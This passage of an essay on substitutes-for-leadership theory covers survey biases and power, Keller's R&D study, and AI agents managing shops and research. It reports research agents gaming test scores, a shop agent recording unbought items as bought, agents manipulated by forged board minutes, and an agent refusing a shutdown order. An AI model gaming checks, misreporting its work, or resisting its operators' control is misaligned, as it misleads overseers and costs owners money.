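| 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | +1 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is exactly zero for the neutral ratings and 0.5 for the recorded ratings. The difference arises because cheerful people give higher marks, but someone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that clear instructions go with good work. If the work were rated instead by an outsider whose mood was unrelated to the employees' moods, the correlation would tend back towards zero.

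Mood in this example means anything that affects a person's answers in general, such as fondness for the boss or a habit of agreeing with statements. Philip Podsakoff, whose surveys belong to the literature that Dionne and colleagues criticised, later wrote extensively about the problem. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) summarises seven analyses that split the variation in survey answers into parts. On average, 41% came from what the questions aimed to measure, 24% came from the method of measurement, and most of the rest was random error.

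The share of variation that comes from the method of measurement depends heavily on the question. In one of the seven analyses, three managers at each of 164 factories in five countries rated their factory's performance in the market. The method accounted for only 4% of the variation in ratings of price and 25% in ratings of product quality, presumably because managers can look up a price but have to form an opinion about quality.

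The averages allow a rough calculation of how much damage the bias does. If two ratings share the whole of the 24%, then:

recorded correlation = 0.41 × true correlation + 0.24

The recorded correlation is 0.24 when there is no true relationship and about 0.57 when the true correlation is 0.8. A shared source can therefore make a weak relationship look stronger than it is and a strong one look weaker. The 2024 review also warns that the bias can go in either direction. Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated, and a few have called it an urban legend.

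### Which findings the charge damages

Common-source bias is less damaging to the theory of substitutes than it first appears, because a respondent's mood affects simple correlations and interactions differently. *Common method bias in regression models with linear, quadratic, and interaction effects* (Siemsen, Roth and Oliveira, 2010) shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, this kind of bias cannot create an interaction, though it can make a real one much harder to detect.

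For example, suppose three employees have moods of −1, 0 and +1. The interaction term multiplies the rating of the leader by the rating of the characteristic, so mood contributes 1, 0 and 1 to it. The contribution is the same for the happiest and unhappiest employees. But mood raises the happy employee's rating of the outcome and lowers the unhappy one's, so the interaction term can't reflect mood's effect on that rating.

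The cancellation works because good and bad moods are symmetrical. If most employees are mildly content and a few are miserable, it can break down and leave a small negative interaction, which looks just like substitution. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026), published in *Organizational Research Methods*, disputes the common belief that such false interactions are impossible. An isolated interaction in a survey is therefore slightly more open to suspicion of common-source bias than it seemed in 2010.

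The large surveys mostly failed to find interactions. Common-source bias usually hides interactions, so if anything it gives the theory's defenders another excuse for that failure. *领导替代理论前沿述评与展望*, a Chinese review of the theory (Yin, Wang and Zhang, 2017), lists the bias with unreliable scales, too little variation and small samples as reasons why weak results may not mean that the theory is wrong. Dionne and colleagues had used the same bias to cast doubt on the theory's positive results.

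The charge does more damage to the claim that the characteristics predict outcomes. Suppose that no leader behaviour or characteristic has any real effect, but every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.24 because of mood. A single rating would then explain about 6% of the variation in the outcome (0.24 squared). For k such ratings in one regression, the share is:

k × 0.24² / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.24)

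With fourteen ratings, one for the leader and thirteen for the characteristics, this comes to about 20%. The false effect of each individual rating falls from 0.24 to about 0.06, because the regression divides the effect of the same mood among all of them. Siemsen and colleagues likewise found that the bias in individual effects generally shrinks as a regression includes more ratings affected by it. So the individual coefficients in the big surveys may be fairly trustworthy, but the totals for variation explained are much less so. Pooling 22 studies doesn't solve this, because an average of inflated correlations is still inflated.

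Researchers can reduce common-source bias by getting the outcome from a different source or by asking about it at a different time. These are the most popular remedies, according to *On the efficacy of psychological separation to address common method variance* (Rubenstein, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Using a different source is often practical for performance but harder for job satisfaction, which only the employee can report. The surveys' results on attitudes will therefore always be more open to suspicion than results on work that someone else has judged.

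The conclusion can depend on who does the rating. In the eye-care shops that Bowen studied, leaders appeared to matter when employees did the rating but not when managers ranked the departments. This difference would arise if employees who liked their boss also rated everything else generously. But ranking departments provides far fewer data points than surveying individual employees, so a real effect of the leader might have gone undetected.

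### Could the surveys have detected a substitute?

Defenders of the theory also argued that the samples were too small. Herman Aguinis, a management researcher, warned in *Statistical Power Problems with Moderated Multiple Regression in Management Research* (1995) that several common features of studies give them too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), so researchers wrongly reject theories about moderation.

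Interactions are easy to miss because an important one can look tiny. Suppose that all variables are measured in standard deviations, and that one more unit of supervision raises the outcome by 0.4 where written procedures are one standard deviation below average, but by only 0.2 where they are one standard deviation above. The better procedures halve the effect of supervision, which is a difference that matters to managers. But the interaction coefficient is just −0.1, and if supervision and procedures are unrelated, the interaction explains only 0.1², or 1%, of the variation in the outcome.

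The next table gives the approximate chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level if the whole regression explains 30% of the variation. The last column assumes that both scales have a reliability of 0.7. The reliability of their product is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so measurement error reduces the observed interaction effect by about half.

| Sample | Chance of detection, perfect scales | Chance of detection, scales with reliability of 0.7 |
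|---|---|---|
| 158 (as in the second police study) | 32% | 18% |
| 612 (as in the 1993 survey) | 84% | 54% |
| 1,539 (as in the 1996 survey) | Over 99% | 91% |

The defence therefore works well for the early studies and partly for the 1993 survey, but not for the 1996 one. If characteristics commonly halved a leader's effect, a survey of 1,539 people should have detected most of these cases. It could still have missed substitutes that reduce the leader's effect by only a tenth or so, but those would hardly justify an organisation dismissing its supervisors.

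The few interactions that did turn up are also weak evidence. Thirteen characteristics and, say, four leader behaviours give 52 possible interactions for each outcome, and we would expect two or three of these to be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

The complaint about power applies to Dionne and colleagues' study. They sampled 940 subordinates, but the Wikipedia article *Substitutes for Leadership Theory* gives their outcome as group effectiveness. A comparison of groups has about 156 cases, one for each leader, so its chance of detecting the interaction above would be roughly one in three. Averaging the ratings of about six subordinates per group makes each measurement more reliable, but it doesn't add groups. The study is therefore good evidence against large moderating effects but rather poor evidence against modest ones.

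Another defence is that the workplaces were too alike. If every employer in a sample scores between 3 and 4 on formalization, researchers learn little about what happens at 1 or 5. Cutting the range to a quarter makes the estimate of the interaction four times less precise, and researchers would need sixteen times as many employees to make up for that.

*An exploration of substitutes for leadership* tested this explanation by sampling a broad range of organisations, chosen using a classification by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. His types include the small firm run directly by its owner and the "professional bureaucracy", such as a hospital, where trained specialists control much of their own work. This time the interactions appeared, and the study concluded that the earlier methods, not Kerr and Jermier's model, had been at fault.

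That is the defenders' best reply, but it leaves doubts. An owner-run firm and a hospital differ in size, pay, education and other ways, so an interaction between leadership and formalization might come from one of those differences. An interaction can also mean that a characteristic strengthens the leader's effect, so finding one is not enough to show substitution. The 1996 survey also covered a wide range of industries and job levels, yet it found few of the predicted patterns. A narrow range of workplaces probably explains some, but not all, of the failures.

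The two sides argued directly in *Substitutes for leadership, or not* (2005), an exchange of letters in *The Leadership Quarterly*. Shelley Dionne and Francis Yammarino stressed the importance of leadership and criticised the concept of a substitute and how researchers measured and tested it. Jon Howell, who had helped design the standard test, and Jennifer Villa defended the concept and tried to clarify it. The two sides agreed only that the concept needed further development.

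This is a modest point of agreement after 27 years, and a substantial concession. A theory that still needs work on its central concept is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed test used the wrong version. Jermier's broad reading of "substitutes", which includes direct effects, also makes the theory hard to refute. The large surveys support the theory under that reading, since the characteristics did predict outcomes, but they mostly don't support it under the stricter definition used in the regression test.

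### Workplaces without a leader

Everyone who rated a leader in these surveys had one, so the surveys could compare attentive leaders with inattentive ones but also can't show what happens when nobody is in charge. Better scales and larger samples wouldn't fix this problem.

An employee who gives the boss the lowest possible score for explaining tasks still has a boss, who may have hired the team, may sign off the work, and could walk in at any moment. Some people work carefully because the boss could walk in, and their care wouldn't show up as an effect of what the boss does day to day.

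Suppose a team gets 40% of its orders right with no supervisor, 85% with one who looks in once a week, and 87% with one who is there every day. A survey would include only the weekly and daily supervisors, so it would show a difference of two percentage points. Its readers might reasonably conclude that supervision hardly matters on this team. If the company then removed the supervisor, accuracy would fall by at least 45 points. The survey's estimate would be correct for the range it covered, but it wouldn't help the company predict the effect of having no supervisor.

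Regression software can extend a straight line to zero supervision, but the data don't show that the relationship stays linear that far. The characteristics may also change without a supervisor, since written procedures go out of date and new members have to learn a group's habits from someone. If the supervisor kept the rulebook current, a survey taken while the supervisor is still there measures the rulebook before it goes out of date.

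The confectionery plant came closer to a real test because it removed supervisory posts. It is ordinary for an AI agent to work through the night with nobody watching, but the employee surveys have no observations of unsupervised work.

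## Research and development teams followed for five years

Robert Keller, a management researcher at the University of Houston, published a study in 2006 that avoided the main weakness of the large surveys. *Transformational Leadership, Initiating Structure, and Substitutes for Leadership* covered 118 research and development teams in five firms. The 674 team members who took part rated their project leader and seven of Kerr and Jermier's thirteen characteristics. A year later, other managers rated each team's technical quality and how well it had kept to its schedule and budget. After five years, Keller used company records to find out how profitable the projects had been and how quickly they had reached the market, but for only 52 of the 118 teams.

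The design addresses most of the concern that common-source bias produced the earlier positive findings. A cheerful engineer may rate the leader highly, but can't raise the rating that a different manager gives the team a year later. The source of the ratings matters in this field. Rosing, Frese and Bausch (2011), in *Explaining the heterogeneity of the leadership-innovation relationship*, pooled 31 samples on transformational leadership and innovation and found an average correlation of .39 where people rated their own innovativeness and .21 where somebody else rated it.

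A year's delay doesn't settle which way causation runs, though. Members of a team that is already doing well may give their leader the credit, and the team may still be doing well a year later for other reasons.

### What predicted technical quality

Keller measured two kinds of leader behaviour, initiating structure and transformational leadership, and the same person can show both. Suppose a team is developing a lighter battery. A leader high on initiating structure divides up the work, schedules the tests and specifies how light the battery has to be. A transformational leader convinces the team that the battery matters and encourages them to ask whether it needs a metal case at all.

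Four variables predicted technical quality in Keller's regression:

| Predictor | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| Transformational leadership | .42 |
| Intrinsically satisfying task | .32 |
| Ability of team members | .24 |
| Initiating structure | .23 |

A standardized coefficient measures every variable in standard deviations, which makes predictors easier to compare when one scale runs from 1 to 5 and another from 1 to 100. Keller's .23 means that if two teams are alike on the other predictors, but one leader provides one standard deviation more structure, we would expect that leader's team to score 0.23 standard deviations higher on technical quality. This would move a team from the middle of the ranking to about the 59th percentile.

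With 118 teams, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least ±0.15, so the order of the four is uncertain. The results do not establish that inspiring people is worth nearly twice as much as organising them.

Initiating structure also predicted the other outcomes. Rosing and colleagues list its simple correlations with all five, alongside those for transformational leadership, which they give as ranges:

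| Outcome | Source | Initiating structure | Transformational leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | Managers, after one year | .23 | .40 to .46 |
| Keeping to schedule | Managers, after one year | .30 | .27 to .30 |
| Keeping to budget | Managers, after one year | .27 | −.13 to .24 |
| Profitability | Company records, after five years | .34 | .28 to .42 |
| Speed to market | Company records, after five years | .39 | .18 to .30 |

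The five-year results are impressive because they come from the company's accounts, which opinions of the leader could not have influenced. They are also imprecise, since with 52 teams a correlation of .39 is compatible with a true value from about .13 to .60. More than half of the original teams are missing, and if abandoned projects were less likely to have usable records, the results mainly describe projects that survived.

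### The features that predicted nothing

Formalization, the most successful substitute in the community hospital, predicted none of the outcomes once the other variables were in the regression. Written rules may be of little use to people trying to make something new. But a leader who provides a lot of structure probably also writes a lot of it down, so the estimated effect of leadership may include some of the effect of the written rules. In the hospital, the estimated effect of formalization may instead include some of the leader's effect.

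Keller dropped four other features (task-provided feedback, professional orientation, distance from the supervisor and need for independence) before the main analysis because they correlated with no measure of performance. This is a sensible way to choose predictors, but it can miss neutralizers, because a feature can cancel a leader's influence without correlating with performance.

For example, suppose teams that share a building with their leader score 6 under a good leader and 4 under a bad one, while teams in a different city from their leader score 5 under either. If good and bad leaders are equally common in both groups, both average 5, so distance has no correlation with performance. Yet having a good leader rather than a bad one adds two points for teams in the same building and nothing for teams in another city.

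Some evidence suggests that distance does work like this. *Leading Virtual Teams* (Hoch and Kozlowski, 2014) studied 101 teams that relied to varying degrees on electronic communication. In more virtual teams, hierarchical leadership was less strongly linked to performance, while structural supports, such as reward and information systems, were more strongly linked to it. Leadership shared among team members was related to performance however virtual the team was. Keller's null result for distance therefore doesn't show that distant leaders have as much influence as close ones.

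The null result for feedback calls for similar caution. An engineer may wait months to learn whether a design works, so feedback from the task may have come too slowly to help much. An AI agent, by contrast, can get a result from an automated test in seconds.

### "Additives" or substitutes

Keller concluded that ability and satisfying work are "additives" to leadership, or supplements in the terms used so far, rather than substitutes for it. The best argument for this is that both kinds of leader behaviour still predicted technical quality after these features were included in the regression. Under the procedure Howell and Dorfman used in the hospital study, such features would count as weak substitutes at most.

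However, Keller reported interactions between leadership and project type, and none between leadership and the features. A regression without an interaction between structure and ability assumes that structure has the same effect at every level of ability. Its coefficient for structure would be about .23 if the effect were .23 in every team, but also if the effect were .46 in the less able half of the teams and zero in the more able half. In the second case, ability would be replacing the leader.

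Keller's study shows that leadership and the features have independent effects, but it doesn't test whether one replaces the other. Podsakoff and colleagues ran that test in 1993 and rarely found replacement, which makes Keller's conclusion plausible. Keller's sample of 118 teams was also too small to settle the question. Under the assumptions used earlier for the large surveys, there was only about a one in four chance of detecting a feature that halves the leader's effect.

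Rosing and colleagues describe two studies of innovation that come closer to a direct test, and in both, the leader's effect depended on another factor. Tierney, Farmer and Graen (1999) found that a good relationship with the boss helped the creativity of employees whose thinking style was less innovative, which suggests that more innovative thinkers needed the boss less. Jung, Wu and Chow (2008) studied 50 organisations and found that the link between transformational leadership and innovation depended partly on low formalization. That could mean that formal rules replaced the leader's influence, as a substitute would, or that they blocked it, as a neutralizer would.

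Even if Keller is right about additives, they can make up for a poor leader. Suppose the average technical quality is 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a team is one standard deviation below average on both leader behaviours but one above on ability and satisfying work. Its expected score is 60 − 4.2 − 2.3 + 2.4 + 3.2 = 59.1, which is almost average. With average leadership, the same team would score 65.6. An employer who looked only at the 59.1 might decide that the team does fine without much leadership, and would miss the 6.5 points that average leadership could add.

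The results for poorly led teams also may not apply to teams with no leader. All 118 teams had one, so the study has the same gap as the employee surveys.

### Why structure helped development more than research

Keller found that initiating structure predicted technical quality more strongly in development projects, which mostly apply existing knowledge to products, than in research projects, which look for new knowledge. Transformational leadership predicted technical quality more strongly in research than in development. Keller (1992), in *Transformational Leadership and the Performance of Research and Development Project Groups*, had found the same pattern in three other industrial organisations.

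Path-goal theory might lead us to expect the opposite. Research is usually vaguer than development, so researchers ought to benefit more from a leader who clarifies the work. The theory and the finding may be compatible, because leaders can clarify only what they know. In development, someone can usually work out the steps in advance, and the team benefits from coordinating them. But the right steps in research may depend on results nobody has yet, so a detailed plan may commit everyone to the leader's guess.

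Other evidence fits this explanation loosely. Across six studies, Rosing and colleagues found an average correlation of .26 between initiating structure and innovation, but the one study of individual creativity found a correlation near zero. They also list three samples in which close monitoring by a supervisor correlated with creativity at −.22 to −.45. Those correlations may partly reflect supervisors monitoring struggling people more closely.

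The evidence for a difference between research and development teams is weaker than it appears, because it comes from two studies, both by Keller. The difference concerns technical quality and may not hold for cost or speed. Keller found that structure was less closely related to the quality of work in research teams than in development teams, but did not find that research teams do better without structure.

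### Directing AI agents in the two kinds of work

If the explanation is right, detailed instructions should help AI agents most when whoever writes them already knows how to do the job. Fixing software bugs is a good example, because programmers have an established routine for it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on four language models on 497 real bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the result. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and a plan missing an important step was generally worse than no plan.

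The two models that tended to follow the routine without being told lost little when the plan was removed, while the other two lost more. This looks like real substitution, with habits from training making written direction less important. Keller didn't report this kind of interaction. But four models is a very small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their habits. They are also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may need such a plan even less.

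General background documents have a worse record than step-by-step plans, much as formalization did in Keller's study. Many software projects now include a "context file" that describes the code and its conventions to agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that files written by a project's own developers raised success by a statistically insignificant 2.4% on average, and that context files increased costs by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, although it could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents mostly failed because they lacked the skill to write the right code, which a better description of the project couldn't supply.

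The evidence suggests that research agents do better with looser direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Agents made to propose ideas, plan, code and test in a fixed sequence produced worse results than agents with no prescribed workflow, because the sequence led them to run full-scale experiments before doing small tests of the assumption behind an idea. This finding comes from development logs, and the researchers didn't confirm it at full scale.

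Agents that each began with a different, deliberately vague line of research progressed faster and reached a higher final score than agents with no assigned starting point, which soon converged on similar ideas. Giving agents specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance worked much worse. These agents seem to have needed someone to give them different starting points, but not to choose their methods.

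The effects of structure varied in other case studies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents settled on an approach too early in pilot runs, so the researchers barred them from starting to write their paper for 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. This kind of structure protects exploration instead of cutting it short. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) attributes an agent's cautious choices largely to a workflow that didn't let it return to an earlier branch, though without a controlled comparison. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study of retrieving telecom support tickets, how researchers organised the agents made no substantial difference to the agents' best results.

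Looser direction also means that someone else must check the work. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether their score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, and calls for people to inspect both results and methods.

Companies may have good reasons to keep a rigid workflow even where it somewhat reduces quality. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 deployed agent systems followed predefined workflows, largely because the people running them wanted to keep control and involve human experts. Keller measured quality, time and money, and so would not have detected that benefit.

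## Procedures and an AI manager in Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent lost money, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, gave the shop newer models, better tools, required checks and a second agent as chief executive. The experiment was messy, but it allows a rough comparison between writing down what a supervisor would insist on and giving the supervisor's job to another AI.

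### A shop that lost money

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's main instructions were to make a profit by selling popular products and to avoid going bankrupt. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

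Claudius had a clear goal but little guidance on how to reach it. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. But when employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

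Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. One asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. When a supervisor corrects a person, the correction can usually be expected to last at least a few weeks. Anthropic concluded that Claudius needed better instructions and tools, including help with memory, and speculated that its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

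### Required checks on price and delivery

The second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, went much better, according to Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025). Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before it replied to a customer's request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters".

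The procedure set out how the agent should prepare a quote, which replaced some of the direction a supervisor would give. It also replaced a little of the checking, because the agent had to compare its first guess with suppliers' actual prices. Written rules had also replaced some of a leader's direction in the hospital Howell and Dorfman studied, though that study measured only staff attitudes.

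The procedure probably worked better than the conversation about discounts because each new request triggered it, so Claudius didn't have to remember a lesson from the previous week. The check also brought in facts from outside the model, which more reasoning about tungsten prices would not have done.

Some of the improvement came from better tools. A rule to check prices is of little use to an agent that can't look them up, and in the second phase Claudius could compare suppliers using a web browser. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could collect payment before ordering.

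### The AI chief executive

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform and to stop it from giving so much away. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it on Slack.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic didn't publish the amounts of money involved, so it isn't clear whether the shop became less generous overall. The next table uses invented figures to show how it could have become more generous.

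| Concession | Average cost | Number before | Number after | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | $3 | 100 | 20 | $300 | $60 |
| Free item | $5 | 20 | 10 | $100 | $50 |
| Refund | $15 | 10 | 30 | $150 | $450 |
| Store credit | $10 | 10 | 20 | $100 | $200 |
| All | | 140 | 80 | $650 | $760 |

In this example, the shop makes far fewer concessions but loses more money on them, because a refund gives up the whole sale and a discount only part of it. In the real shop, the total cost of concessions could have risen or fallen. Refunds might also have risen just because the shop was selling more.

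Seymour's own rules may have encouraged the shift. In one message, it banned prices with a margin below 50%, which ruled out most discounts but didn't cover refunds. A human manager who cared about profit would presumably have noticed that the shop was losing money through refunds instead.

Seymour, the AI chief executive, refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%. Some approvals may have been right, for instance if an order never arrived, and a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that a checker is useless. But Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour.

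Seymour had other weaknesses as a supervisor. Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Seymour's arithmetic was also unreliable. One progress report put revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

### Why the manager missed the same mistakes

Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many of the same blind spots, which would make their errors correlated.

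This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it with a manager that ran on a different model. A competitor's model might have been nearly as lenient with customers, because developers generally train their models to be helpful. Poor instructions were probably also part of the problem, because firmer ones eventually stopped some of Seymour's bad habits, including the all-night conversations.

Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear separation of roles, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius did a different job from Claudius, so its usefulness didn't depend on spotting what Claudius had missed.

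### An illegal contract and a mistaken election

One of Anthropic's engineers asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour supported the idea, found prices of $0.50 to $0.80 per pound at two wholesalers, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 per pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.90 per pound, for example, the shop would owe 400 × $0.25 = $100.

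The agents had looked up the price, which the procedure for new products was meant to ensure. But the procedure didn't include checking whether the deal was legal, and the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans contracts of this kind. Another employee happened to know this and told the agents, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

The onion contract was also bad business. If $0.65 was a fair estimate, the shop was taking on a risk with no expected profit. Checking that a price is realistic doesn't establish that the shop should make the deal.

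The mistaken election happened when staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed an employee who said, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

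Claudius had no reliable way to count votes or to establish who could appoint its boss. Better procedures could help with the counting, but someone outside the shop still needed the authority to overrule the result. In both incidents, people stopped the agents. The shop was partly relying on luck, because the employee who knew about onions wasn't assigned to check contracts.

### What the comparison can show

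In the second phase, Anthropic introduced new models, tools, instructions, procedures and colleagues at the same time, and it kept adjusting the setup throughout. It had no control group. Because it had machines in three cities, it could have required the price checks in one city and left them out in another to better measure their effect. The high ranking of procedures is the judgement of people who watched the shop closely, and Anthropic gives no separate estimate of how much the procedures affected profit.

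Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts might have fallen without Seymour. Because Seymour was an AI, its poor record is weak evidence of how a competent human manager would have done.

People also still approved the purchases. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. The procedures may therefore have reduced the number of bad orders that reached that person without making human approval unnecessary. In the theory's terms, the procedures are at least a supplement, because they improved the outcome. To call them a substitute, we would need to know that human approval mattered less once they were in place.

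### The Wall Street Journal trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished.

The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had no AI manager. It followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but began breaking them after nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One reporter, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages to give everything away for a day. One of her colleagues then invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it cut all its prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

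The agent could make single purchases of up to $80 without human approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so a person presumably approved the order. That may have been reasonable in an experiment designed to see what would go wrong, but an approval step offers little protection if the approver wants to see what happens.

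The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour in charge. Seymour ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then Long produced a forged document stating that the company existed to bring joy to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

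Long only had to convince Seymour that someone more senior had decided on free snacks, not that they were good business. Price research would not have helped, but a required check might have, such as a rule that any change in who is in charge must come through a channel customers can't use.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. The trial is therefore a harsh test of the setup and probably overstates how easily strangers could fool a commercial product.

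### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the office vending machine had done so well within six months that it became boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so, and an Andon agent did less well in Fortune's own trial. About 25 of the magazine's journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference, and it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before.

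The same agent did reject a forged letter on hotel letterhead. However, the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, so it may have refused because of the goods without recognising the forgery, and the rejection may not show progress since the *Journal* trial. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. That was arguably right, since any customer could otherwise close the business, but it means the owner needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

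In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with human baristas and a manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged permits and hired staff competently, but was poor at buying supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

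Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because the agent forgets old orders once they drop out of it. A procedure like the one in Anthropic's shop seems well suited to this problem. If Mona had to look up the stock and recent orders before every purchase, it wouldn't need to remember them.

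The café hasn't become profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded its sales on many days. Many new cafés lose money, though, and nobody ran a similar one under a human manager for comparison.

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, provides a more useful lesson about procedures. Andon Labs gave its manager, an AI agent called Luna, $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules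 and decide whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna had an apparently adequate written rule, but nothing prompted it to apply the rule when the employee was late. In Anthropic's shop, by contrast, each product request triggered the price check. People at Andon Labs had to prompt Luna themselves, which is a small but necessary amount of supervision. Petersson thought a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner.

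Accounts differ on how much people supervise Luna. An SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote that humans still have to rubber-stamp its decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about the shop, Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first, and describes reporting broken tools and raising strategic doubts with a human "Board". Luna and the reporter may each be unaware of some of what happens in the shop. Most likely, Luna makes routine decisions alone and people review the serious ones, as they did with the dismissal.

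The staff do some supervising too. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk called Felix to pick it up. Felix sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. He told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

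By September the shop had $60,000 left. The shop's losses may not reflect what current models can do, since Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August and had moved to the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 by December, when KQED published *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). In its post, Luna takes full responsibility for the results: "If this store fails, it's my failure". But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so it would have to cover the costs if the shop failed.

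## Software rewrites checked by automated tests

An agent that writes software can often learn within seconds whether its code works, while an agent running a shop may wait weeks to learn whether a price was right. The software agent does this by running automated tests, which are small programs that run a piece of software and compare the result with the correct one. The tests provide task-provided feedback, meaning information about success that comes from the work itself. In Keller's research and development teams, such feedback predicted nothing, perhaps because it came too slowly. In 2026 several companies had agents rewrite large programs in a new programming language and left much of the checking to tests.

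### Porting Bun to a new language

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes one of these projects step by step. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

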